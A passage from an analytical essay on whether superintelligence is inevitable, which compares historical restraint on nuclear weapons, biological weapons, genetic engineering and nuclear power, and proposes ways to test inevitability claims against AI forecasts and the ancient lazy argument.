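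Nuclear weapons have still spread, though slowly. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have all acquired them since Kennedy spoke. The treaty also let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, on the understanding that they would move towards disarmament. SIPRI reports that they are moving away from it, and that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement on a final document.

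Nuclear nonproliferation is a good precedent for stopping the spread of a technology, but not for preventing its invention. Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. If superintelligence followed the same course, somebody would still build it, even if eight out of nine countries that wanted it never got it.

### Biological weapons

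President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, even though such weapons could kill huge numbers of people at a fraction of the price of nuclear ones. His advisers doubted that they would be much use in a war, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. It also did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it.

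The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

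The Soviet Union broke the ban for about 20 years. This is the best historical example of the cheating that American and Chinese officials fear under an AI agreement. The United States suspected cheating after Sverdlovsk but did not restart its own programme. A state can tolerate cheating by others when it has another way to defend itself.

Sandberg thinks the taboo against biological weapons still limits their spread, even without enforcement, but he expects the risk to grow. A taboo that most states respect is useful when each violation does limited harm. It would be much less useful against superintelligence, because one secret project could be enough to build it.

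### Genetic engineering

Some restraint is temporary. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments with greater possible danger and still prohibited some experiments. American funding bodies turned the rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the work proved safer than people had feared.

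The scientists delayed their experiments by about seven months. Like the AI developers who paused training in 2026, they stopped voluntarily and decided for themselves when to resume. But they had no customers to lose, since the industry based on their discovery hardly existed yet. The moratorium shows that researchers can stop long enough to write rules, which is easier than stopping permanently.

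The restraint on heritable genome editing has lasted longer. Editing an embryo changes genes that the resulting person can pass on, so it could spare a family's descendants an inherited disease. Many countries prohibit it, and scientists who try it risk their careers. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it could make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to hold back.

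In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Sandberg cites the case as an example of somebody eventually doing whatever is possible. It is also an example of a ban working, because other clinics didn't rush to copy him after he showed it could be done.

The temptation has been small so far, however. Editing can cause unintended changes, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead. Sandberg similarly thinks governments succeeded in banning human cloning because hardly anyone wanted it. We will know more about how strong the restraint is if editing becomes safe and offers advantages that screening can't.

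### Civil nuclear power

The best figures on what people gave up by limiting a technology come from civil nuclear power. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares countries that made very different choices about nuclear power.

Germany's government decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident set off huge protests, and the last ones shut down in April 2023. The Japanese government had confirmed one death from the accident's radiation. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants caused a net loss of $3.2 billion a year, because it added $1.6 billion in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage and saved $0.2 billion on waste and the risk of accidents. Air pollution from the plants that replaced them also caused about 1,100 early deaths a year.

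Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected them in a 2011 referendum.

The United States never banned nuclear power nationally, but local campaigners stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. The state later passed a moratorium that is now nearly 50 years old, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*. Elsewhere, federal regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger isn't sure whether opponents of nuclear power intended this or regulators had no reason to care about cost.

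He estimates that under better rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, it would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths. But he stresses that the costs of nuclear power are highly disputed.

A country can give up a valuable technology for decades without stopping others from using it, as nuclear power shows. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, and China and India are building many new reactors. Even in the United States, restraint is weakening because technology companies are backing a nuclear revival to power their AI data centres, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes.

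### Restraint or lack of profit?

A sceptic can object that many technologies on these lists were unprofitable or immature, so giving them up took no restraint. Electric cars, for example, were as common as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s. Maas writes that they declined because people saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A simpler explanation is that petrol cars could go much further. A kilogram of petrol holds hundreds of times as much energy as a kilogram of the batteries of that time, which more than makes up for the engine wasting most of it.

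The two explanations overlap, since people who want to tour want a car with a long range. Culture could also have slowed the technology, because a more fashionable electric car would have attracted more money for battery research. But electric cars returned once batteries improved, which suggests poor batteries were the main obstacle.

To separate restraint from lack of profit, let *b* be what a builder expects to gain, *k* what the project would cost if nobody objected, and *r* the extra cost that opposition adds through laws, delays, penalties or shame. The builder goes ahead if *b* is more than *k* + *r*. Restraint makes the difference only if

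*k* < *b* < *k* + *r*.

If *b* is less than *k*, the project would have failed anyway, however loudly people opposed it.

Nobody can measure these numbers directly, but historical evidence can help estimate them. Budgets and secret memos show what the builders expected to gain, and a country where few people objected gives a rough idea of *k*. If people rush to build a technology after opposition fades, and the technology itself hasn't changed, that is strong evidence that opposition had been holding it back. If the rush follows a technical improvement instead, as with electric cars, the technology had probably been immature.

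Heninger starts from a cost of about $150 per megawatt-hour for American nuclear power, of which construction makes up 80 per cent, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American price. At that price, construction would cost $30 and the total would fall to $60. By the estimates he uses, coal costs between $70 and $160 and gas between $40 and $70. So opposition may well explain why American companies didn't replace coal with nuclear power, but gas might have been cheaper than nuclear power anyway. The $90 difference between the two nuclear totals is an upper limit on *r*, since South Korean builders may have had other advantages, such as more practice.

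South Africa's nuclear bombs pass the test easily because the country had already built them. The American biological arsenal also passes, although nuclear weapons had reduced its value. Human cloning probably fails because so few people wanted it.

Lack of profit could be enough to stop people from building superintelligence, though. AI Impacts leaves out cases in which people gave up a technology because it would have harmed them, but losing control of a superintelligence would harm its builders along with everyone else. Grace argues that no deep economic force pushes people to build an AI that would probably destroy them, just as none pushes them to build a useless machine. In the formula, *b* would fall below *k*, and builders who believed in the danger would not be tempted to build it.

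### The conditions for lasting restraint

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when a single authority can decide and enforce. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. He adds that no ban he examined was completely effective.

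Four conditions are worth comparing across the cases:

| Technology | Who could build it | Visible inputs | Agreement about the harm | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of states | Yes | Broad | An ally's protection |
| Biological weapons | Many states | Few | Broad | Nuclear weapons |
| Recombinant DNA | A limited number of laboratories | Few | Broad among researchers | Safer experiments |
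| Heritable genome editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Few | Broad so far | Embryo screening |
| Civil nuclear power | Dozens of states | Yes | Differs by country | Coal, gas and renewables |
| Frontier AI | A few companies in two countries | Yes, for now | Disputed | Less capable AI, for some purposes |

Restraint on biological weapons and genome editing has survived, imperfectly, even though many actors are capable of pursuing them and few of the inputs are visible. Restraint therefore doesn't strictly require few actors or visible inputs. All five historical cases had a substitute. The sample is small and restraint mostly succeeded in it, so it can't prove that a substitute is necessary, but it fits the common-sense view that people give things up more easily when they have an alternative.

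The availability of substitutes is the condition that frontier AI meets least well. Less capable systems could do much of the work that companies want, and perhaps find many of the cures that patients hope for. But a government that believes superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage will see no substitute for it, except an agreement that stops its rivals from gaining that advantage.

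People also disagree about the harm, as Amodei and Trump do. Opinion can change quickly after an accident, as it did in Germany after Fukushima. But Germany's response was out of proportion to the deaths from radiation, so a frightening AI accident might lead governments to ban something that isn't very dangerous.

According to Maas, people have also found it easier to abandon a technology when it required long, uncertain effort with no profitable product along the way, or when it belonged to a single institution. AI meets neither condition, because developers can sell each improved model and several of them compete. He thinks AI also lacks most of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible.

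Sandberg also finds that bans affect research and business more than they affect people already breaking the law, which is more encouraging for those who want restraint. Drug use is still widespread after decades of prohibition, but prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs. Frontier AI depends on researchers who publish under their own names and companies that need investors, and both have a lot to lose by breaking the law.

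### How long will AI development stay concentrated?

Borretti's *On Inevitability* bases its case for restraint on how few people can advance AI. He argues that nuclear proliferation once seemed more inevitable, because many countries wanted the bomb and even one as poor as North Korea could build it, whereas only the United States and China are in the AI race. He also claims that the leading AI companies have little political power to oppose regulation. This is hard to believe, because their chief executives sign agreements with the president.

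A ban on superintelligence is more likely to last when there are few potential builders, because it fails as soon as one of them succeeds in breaking it. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of doing so, the ban has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving ten years with five potential builders (0.99⁵⁰) and about a 0.7 per cent chance with 50 (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

Falling costs could increase the number of organizations able to build superintelligence. Suppose it cost $100 billion to build at first, and the price halved every year as chips and methods improved. After ten years it would cost about $98 million, which hundreds of companies could afford. If the price halved only every two years, it would cost about $3.1 billion after ten years, and far fewer could pay. Copying the leader's methods or weights would lower the cost further.

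But a ban would probably also make the price of AI fall more slowly, because the leading companies pay for much of the research and buy many of the chips that make AI cheaper. If they stopped, improvements would still continue, because people also want better chips for games, phones and science.

In the meantime, governments could control computing power much as they control nuclear material. Chip makers would record who buys the most advanced chips, owners of large data centres would declare them, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be. A law like the one Aguirre proposes would then limit the computation anyone could use to train a model. The supply chain makes this easier because a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips.

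Chips are harder to police than bomb material in one respect. Few civilian businesses need weapons-grade uranium, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one for customers. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Governments might also fail to find chips that companies bought before the controls began.

The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a fixed limit would allow abilities that take about 1,000 times as much computation today. A limit that first applied to training runs on 100,000 chips would, to remain as strict, have to cover runs of the same length on about 100 of those chips ten years later. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and ordinary businesses as well as a few giant data centres.

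## How to test an inevitability claim

Governments could try such a limit and see whether it held. But many people state the inevitability claim so that neither result could refute it. If the limit failed, they would say they had been right, and if it held for 20 years, they would say it had only delayed superintelligence. To test the claim, we need a version that could turn out to be false.

### Claims without dates

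No event could refute Vinge's best-known sentence, that the Singularity will happen if it can. However long the world went without one, he could answer that it was still to come or that it had turned out to be impossible.

An undated claim can still be well supported. Billions of people have been born and none has lived much past 120, so we know that a healthy child will eventually die, even though we don't know when. We have never observed another civilisation decide whether to build superintelligence, so an undated claim about it has to rest on arguments about causes, such as competition.

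The forecast needs a calendar date, because people can renew a relative one such as "within 30 years" every year. Vinge mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for 30 years, and added calendar dates to his own forecast to avoid the same criticism.

### Hindsight

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published an experiment in which people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, then asked how likely each ending had been. People tended to give a higher probability to whichever ending he had told them, even when it was false. Similarly, someone who knows that an invention succeeded is likely to overestimate how probable its success was.

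The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues in *Knowing Machines* that successful technologies look inevitable partly because success improves them. Suppose two designs start out equally good and one wins the first big order by luck. Its maker spends the income on research, its users gain experience, and ten years later it is clearly better. An engineer who compared them then would think the winner had always been superior. Large language models may look like the only possible route to AGI for the same reason. They have received most of the money, so we don't know how good the alternatives would be with the same investment.

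One way to check an inevitability claim for hindsight bias is to read what people wrote beforehand. Elisha Gray's lawyer thought the telephone wasn't worth serious attention. The telephone therefore didn't look inevitable to at least one well-informed person in 1876, though it may have been inevitable anyway.

### Trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. He argued that a law of nature holds wherever its conditions are met, whereas a trend is a fact about a particular place and period. A population might grow for centuries and then start to shrink within a decade. To predict that a trend will continue, we have to know which conditions it depends on and have a reason to expect them to last. Popper thought that his opponents, whom he called historicists, failed to imagine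 that those conditions could change.

Trends in the speed of travel show why the conditions matter. On his website, The Technium, Kevin Kelly describes a curve that correctly pointed to a satellite in 1957 and to a Moon landing about a third of a century earlier than enthusiasts such as Arthur C. Clarke had expected. But many people in the 1960s, MacKenzie notes, wrongly predicted that airliners would keep getting faster. Two superpowers were willing to pay almost anything for better rockets, while airlines had to make a profit from their passengers. The conditions behind the space race didn't last. The United States cut the budget once it had won, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

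People who expect a trend to level off can make the same mistake. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, though he warned that the forecast was only notional. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and rising.

Fisher and Severini also quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and called the resulting future "unstoppable". Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on the most advanced microchips, has depended on a growing research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity was falling in chips and many other fields, and that across the economy it halved about every 13 years. To maintain the same overall rate of progress, total research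 effort must therefore double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5 per cent a year. It could grow much faster if AI did the research, or shrink if investors or governments cut funding, and we can't tell from the past trend which will happen.

Popper also argued that the growth of knowledge affects history, and that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. This is a good reason not to be certain about superintelligence, and it seems to count against Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that the Singularity was more certain than the technical steps leading to it, which nobody could yet predict. But Popper's argument doesn't rule out giving superintelligence a probability. A doctor can estimate the chance of a cure for some disease within ten years without knowing what the cure will be.

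### Predictions that change what people do

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect the outcome it predicts, because companies and governments may act on it. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped it come true. Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a bank run. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail.

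MacKenzie argues that Moore's law is partly a prophecy of this kind. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years. Companies used the expected rate to decide what to design and where to invest, which let them coordinate without signing any agreement. A chip maker that expected its rivals to keep up the pace had to plan to do the same, and its equipment suppliers had to plan for the chips it would want to make. In the 1990s the American chip industry also drew up shared roadmaps, which turned the expected pace into explicit targets. According to the management scholar Mollick (2006), foreign competition led the industry to treat the law as a fact.

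MacKenzie's interviews with supercomputer designers show how such an expectation works. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the business roughly agreed that speeds would rise tenfold every five years. The designer of a machine called the ETA10 told MacKenzie that he had therefore aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. An expert had told the designer to expect chips about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors. The expectation also limited designers' ambitions. A machine that went far beyond it would have been riskier and more expensive, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million.

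His example of missile accuracy is closer to the debate about AI. Some people disliked more accurate missiles because a country that had them might be tempted to destroy its enemy's weapons in a surprise attack. But they often thought that greater accuracy was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it, so they didn't oppose it. MacKenzie thinks their failure to oppose it helped make it possible.

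He doesn't claim that belief is enough, since the prophecy about airliners failed. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* likewise attributes the law to both physical limits and human decisions.

Fisher and Severini apply the same idea to AGI. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company that thinks nobody can stop AGI sees no point in holding back and a large reward for being first. They add that admitting how uncertain the prediction is would give governments and companies more room to choose.

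The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a new type of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized. Technology and Society traces the Manhattan Project back to this letter, and points out that Germany, the opponent the Americans believed they were racing, never made a sustained effort to build the bomb. Belief in a rival's program can prompt a project like this, but it can't make the technology possible, whether that is a fission bomb or superintelligence.

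Whether belief could make superintelligence inevitable depends on how strong its effect is, which Fisher and Severini don't estimate. Suppose that superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of arriving by some date if nobody expected it, and that each percentage point of belief adds half a point by attracting money. If people are 90 per cent sure, the real chance is 20 + 45 = 65 per cent. If they find this out and lower their belief to 65 per cent, the chance falls to 52.5 per cent, and so on, until both settle at 40 per cent. In this example, belief doubles the chance of superintelligence but leaves it far from inevitable. For confidence to sustain itself, the effect would have to be stronger, as it is in a bank run.

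Predictions can also prevent what they predict. MacKenzie suggests that there have been few major computer accidents partly because engineers feared them and took care. President Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons was meant to work the same way. If many people believe that superintelligence is coming and will be disastrous, governments might stop it, so a forecaster can't assume that belief in superintelligence always speeds up its development.

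### Who benefits from the claim

AI companies benefit when people believe superintelligence is inevitable. They can use the claim to persuade investors that the market is certain to exist and legislators that restrictions are pointless, much as they can use talk of a race with China. People who warn about AI may have interests too, since safety researchers need donations and critics of the industry sell books. According to Fisher and Severini, Marc Andreessen described people who warn about AI as either naive or opportunistic. He counted among the opportunists chief executives who want regulation to protect them from new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI and would gain from less regulation.

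Nearly everyone in this debate has an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Anyone can check whether companies lose customers when they slow down, or how many factories make advanced chips, and the answers don't depend on who is asking.

A speaker's interests matter when we have to take their word for something. Suppose a chief executive is 90 per cent likely to call superintelligence inevitable whether or not it is, because the claim attracts investors either way. Hearing the claim should then leave a listener's confidence in it unchanged. If a disinterested engineer would make the same claim 90 per cent of the time when it was true but only 30 per cent of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise a listener's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent.

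Even sincere experts may be unrepresentative. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) relied on surveys of AI researchers. Fisher and Severini point out that 31 per cent of the people approached in the more recent survey replied, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys. Researchers who think AGI is a silly topic probably didn't answer.

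### A procedure

The following steps turn a claim of inevitability into one that evidence can count against:

1. Define the outcome clearly enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Fix a calendar date.
3. State which conditions the forecast holds constant, such as continued investment or the absence of new laws.
4. Name in advance some observations that would lower your confidence.
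5. Estimate the probability of the outcome by that date twice, once with coordinated restraint and once without it.

Most forecasts of AI leave out the last step, which is the one that distinguishes what is inevitable from what is merely likely. Let *r* be the probability that the main countries jointly restrain AI, *v* the probability of superintelligence by the date if they do, and *u* the probability if they don't. The overall probability is then

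*rv* + (1 − *r*)*u*.

Suppose two forecasters each give an overall probability of 80 per cent and set *r* at 10 per cent. One thinks restraint would make no difference, so *u* and *v* are both 80 per cent. The other sets *u* at 88 per cent and *v* at 8 per cent, which also gives 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 88 = 80 per cent. Despite giving the same forecast, they disagree sharply about whether people can avoid superintelligence. Superintelligence is inevitable only if *v* is close to 100 per cent.

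The last step is to estimate how restraint would change the chance of superintelligence. Comparing cases where governments chose restraint with cases where they didn't can mislead, because governments are more likely to act when superintelligence looks close. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is hard, nobody builds it by the date, and governments don't restrain AI. If it is easy, somebody certainly builds it unless governments stop them. Governments try to do so half the time, and half of those attempts succeed. Superintelligence then arrives in 50 per cent of the cases with restraint and only 33 per cent of those without it. Restraint seems to make superintelligence more likely, although it halves the chance wherever governments try it. A forecaster should instead compare a policy of always restraining AI, which gives a 25 per cent chance here, with a policy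 of never doing so, which gives 50 per cent.

### Vinge's forecast

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This forecast is unusually easy to test because it gives both an earliest and a latest date.

The outcome needs a tighter definition. Vinge counted people working closely with computers as one route to superhuman intelligence. He also thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on probably any written intelligence test, so under a loose enough definition, superhuman intelligence already existed when he predicted it. A forecaster could define superintelligent AI as a system that, without human help, outperforms the best experts at nearly every task on a list of cognitive tasks written in advance.

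Vinge also said he believed the event would happen within 30 years, or by 2023. That date has passed, but his wider range runs to the end of 2030. Suppose "surprised" means a 5 per cent chance that it comes before 2005 and a 5 per cent chance that it comes after 2030, with the other 90 per cent spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. Each of those years then gets about 3.5 per cent. If nobody has built superintelligence by the end of 2026, the four remaining years have 13.8 per cent between them and the period after 2030 has 5 per cent, so the chance that it comes after 2030 has risen from 5 per cent to 5/18.8, or about 27 per cent. The even spread is a crude assumption, and anyone impressed by recent progress in AI would give more weight to those four years.

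Vinge based his dates on steady improvement in computer hardware, so this is the main condition he held constant. He didn't assume that governments would leave AI alone.

Vinge also named an observation that would count against him, a levelling off of hardware performance in the early 2000s, but he didn't specify how to measure performance. Processor clock speeds rose much more slowly after about 2005, which a critic could have cited as the levelling off. A supporter could have replied that the number of components on a chip kept growing, and total computing power with it. Such a stall would have tested only whether superintelligence is feasible. Vinge named nothing that would count against his view that restraint must fail. One observation that could is governments enforcing a joint limit on AI training for ten years while chips keep getting cheaper. If serious enforcement collapsed within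 two years, that would support him.

Here is how the possible results at the end of 2030 would bear on his forecast and on the inevitability claim:

| | Someone has built superintelligence | Nobody has built it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments had enforced no joint limit | The forecast was right, but we still don't know whether restraint would have worked | The forecast was wrong, but the claim could still be true at a later date |
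| Governments had enforced a joint limit | Strong evidence for the claim | Evidence against the claim, unless superintelligence was not yet feasible anyway |

Only the bottom row tests whether people can avoid superintelligence, and no government has yet enforced the kind of limit it describes. By 2031 we may know that Vinge was right about the date, but still not know whether people could have prevented superintelligence.

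### What current forecasts measure

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when companies will develop what it calls an Automated Coder. This is AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An Automated Coder would be well short of superintelligence. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

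In its August 2026 update, the group said its dates had moved slightly earlier and now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. It admitted that it hadn't been clear about this before. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for other causes of delay, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Readers couldn't have known whether the previous dates accounted for a possible government slowdown.

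Kokotajlo's simplest method shows what this assumption does. He estimates that AI currently doubles the speed of coding at the leading companies, so the gain over unaided coding is 1. He expects this gain to double every five months and puts the Automated Coder at a 20-fold speed-up, which is a gain of 19. The time required is

5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months,

or about May 2028. Now suppose that governments capped computing power and the doubling time rose to 20 months. The same calculation would give about 85 months, or the autumn of 2033. The earlier date tells us how soon companies could get there if nobody slowed them down. It can't tell us whether anyone will.

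The group also extrapolated from company revenue and from the length of the tasks AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this agreement as some reason for confidence. But each method feeds into the same larger model, and the forecasters chose the numbers. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Even if the three methods were fully independent, they would share the assumption that nobody intervenes.

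Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gives a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that governments will delay it beyond 2035 would multiply the second figure by 0.7, which gives 56 per cent. The forecasters evidently think policy can make a difference, since in July and August the AI Futures Project also published a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A* and proposals for pacing AI development in the United States.

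The other forecast has a quite different condition, which is that most of a panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave the condition an 80 per cent chance of being met. If it is met, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

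The widely quoted date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 per cent in about 2057 or 2058. So an expert could give 2050 as the date and still think AGI probably won't have arrived by then.

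The 80 per cent also doesn't measure how inevitable AGI is, because it doesn't depend on what makes up the other 20 per cent. That 20 per cent might stand for worlds where AGI is too difficult, a war stops research, governments ban it, or the panel can't agree on whether what it sees is AGI. If AGI were too difficult in all of these worlds, restraint might be hopeless. If bans succeeded in all of them, AGI would be avoidable, though people would probably not avoid it.

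The two groups may disagree less than the gap between their dates implies, because they were forecasting different milestones under different conditions. They probably do disagree, though, and recent evidence suggests that the survey's experts are too cautious. They expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed tasks of 3.1 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that both groups had also underestimated progress on three earlier tests. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group of experts has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

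More accurate forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive still wouldn't measure whether it is inevitable, but researchers could ask forecasters about that directly. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect in several hypothetical scenarios for AI progress. A similar survey could ask for the probability of superintelligence by 2040 if the United States and China enforced a shared cap on computing power from 2028, and again if they didn't. The answers would be guesses, because nobody has tried such a cap. But they would show whether someone who puts the probability at 90 per cent without the cap would still say 90 per cent with it, or only 30.

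## What inevitability would imply for action

Suppose all the forecasters answered 99 per cent, with and without the cap, and were right. Many people would conclude that nothing they did about superintelligence could matter, or that they might as well help to build it. Philosophers were arguing about the first inference more than 2,000 years ago.

### The lazy argument

The Roman statesman Cicero gives the standard version of the lazy argument in *De Fato* (1942 translation). If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Greek philosophers gave the argument its name because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

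Chrysippus, a Stoic who believed that everything happens by fate, replied that some outcomes are fated together with the actions that produce them. Even if Laius is fated to have a son, he won't have one without sleeping with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he needs an opponent. In the same way, your call to the doctor may be as fated as your recovery.

The mistake is to infer "you would recover whatever you did" from "you will recover". Suppose 90 per cent of patients who call a doctor recover, compared with only 30 per cent of those who don't. Someone who is going to call the doctor will probably recover, but would probably not recover without the call.

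Superintelligence is like Milo's match in this respect, since it can't happen unless people build it. Even a perfectly reliable prediction that they will build it would not show that they would succeed if governments tried to stop them. Chrysippus's reply shows only that a forecast can't establish the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, and that claim could still be true.

An outcome can also depend on what everyone does without depending on what any one person does. A motorway will be jammed at rush hour whether or not I drive to work, but it would be clear if everyone stayed at home. A developer may be right that superintelligence will arrive with or without its help, but it doesn't follow that superintelligence would arrive if every developer stopped.

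Cicero's example of an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's actions is that Socrates will die on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this a poor choice, because when Socrates dies depends on what he does. A better example would have been that he will die some day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* defines fatalism as the view that the future is inevitable and that we are powerless to shape it. But an event can be inevitable without our being powerless to shape it, since people can't avoid dying but can do a lot to affect when and how they die.

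The sceptic Carneades rejected Chrysippus's answer. He argued that if earlier causes fix everything, they also fix whether you call the doctor, so nothing is in your power. He concluded that fate doesn't control everything, because some things plainly are in our power. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a later version of the lazy argument as a real problem for the Stoics. But a minister deciding whether to sign a treaty on AI doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if her decision is already fixed, she doesn't know what it is, and she can only make it by comparing the consequences of signing and not signing.

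### From "eventually" to "now"

Barnett and colleagues think people can only hasten full automation or wait for it, so they end by inviting software engineers to help hasten it at Mechanize. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago finds this inconsistent and compares Mechanize with Karl Marx, who thought history guaranteed a revolution but still wrote a pamphlet to start one.

Barnett and his co-founders, like accelerationists, can answer that they are working to change the date, not the outcome. That is consistent, since they accept that bans can cause delay. But if people can change the date, those who want an early one need a reason for it, and the inevitability of the outcome doesn't provide one.

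Suppose that superintelligence could arrive soon, later or never. If it is inevitable, "never" is no longer an option, but the other two keep their order:

| Preference, from best to worst | Best choice if people can avoid it | Best choice if it is inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Soon, later, never | Soon | Soon |
| Later, soon, never | Later | Later |
| Never, later, soon | Never | Later |
| Never, soon, later | Never | Soon |

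Only someone who thinks that superintelligence would be bad and that waiting would make it worse (the last row) would go from opposing it to hurrying it. Borretti's remark about dying today applies to people in the third row, who want to put off a bad outcome for as long as possible.

Barnett and his co-founders belong in the first row. They argue separately that full automation is desirable because it could bring cures that greatly extend billions of lives, end chronic pain and create vast wealth. If they are right, people should hasten automation even if they could avoid it. An operation that a patient is certain to need eventually is a better comparison for their view than death. If the operation gets safer every year but the patient is in pain, the right date depends on how quickly the risk is falling and how bad the pain is.

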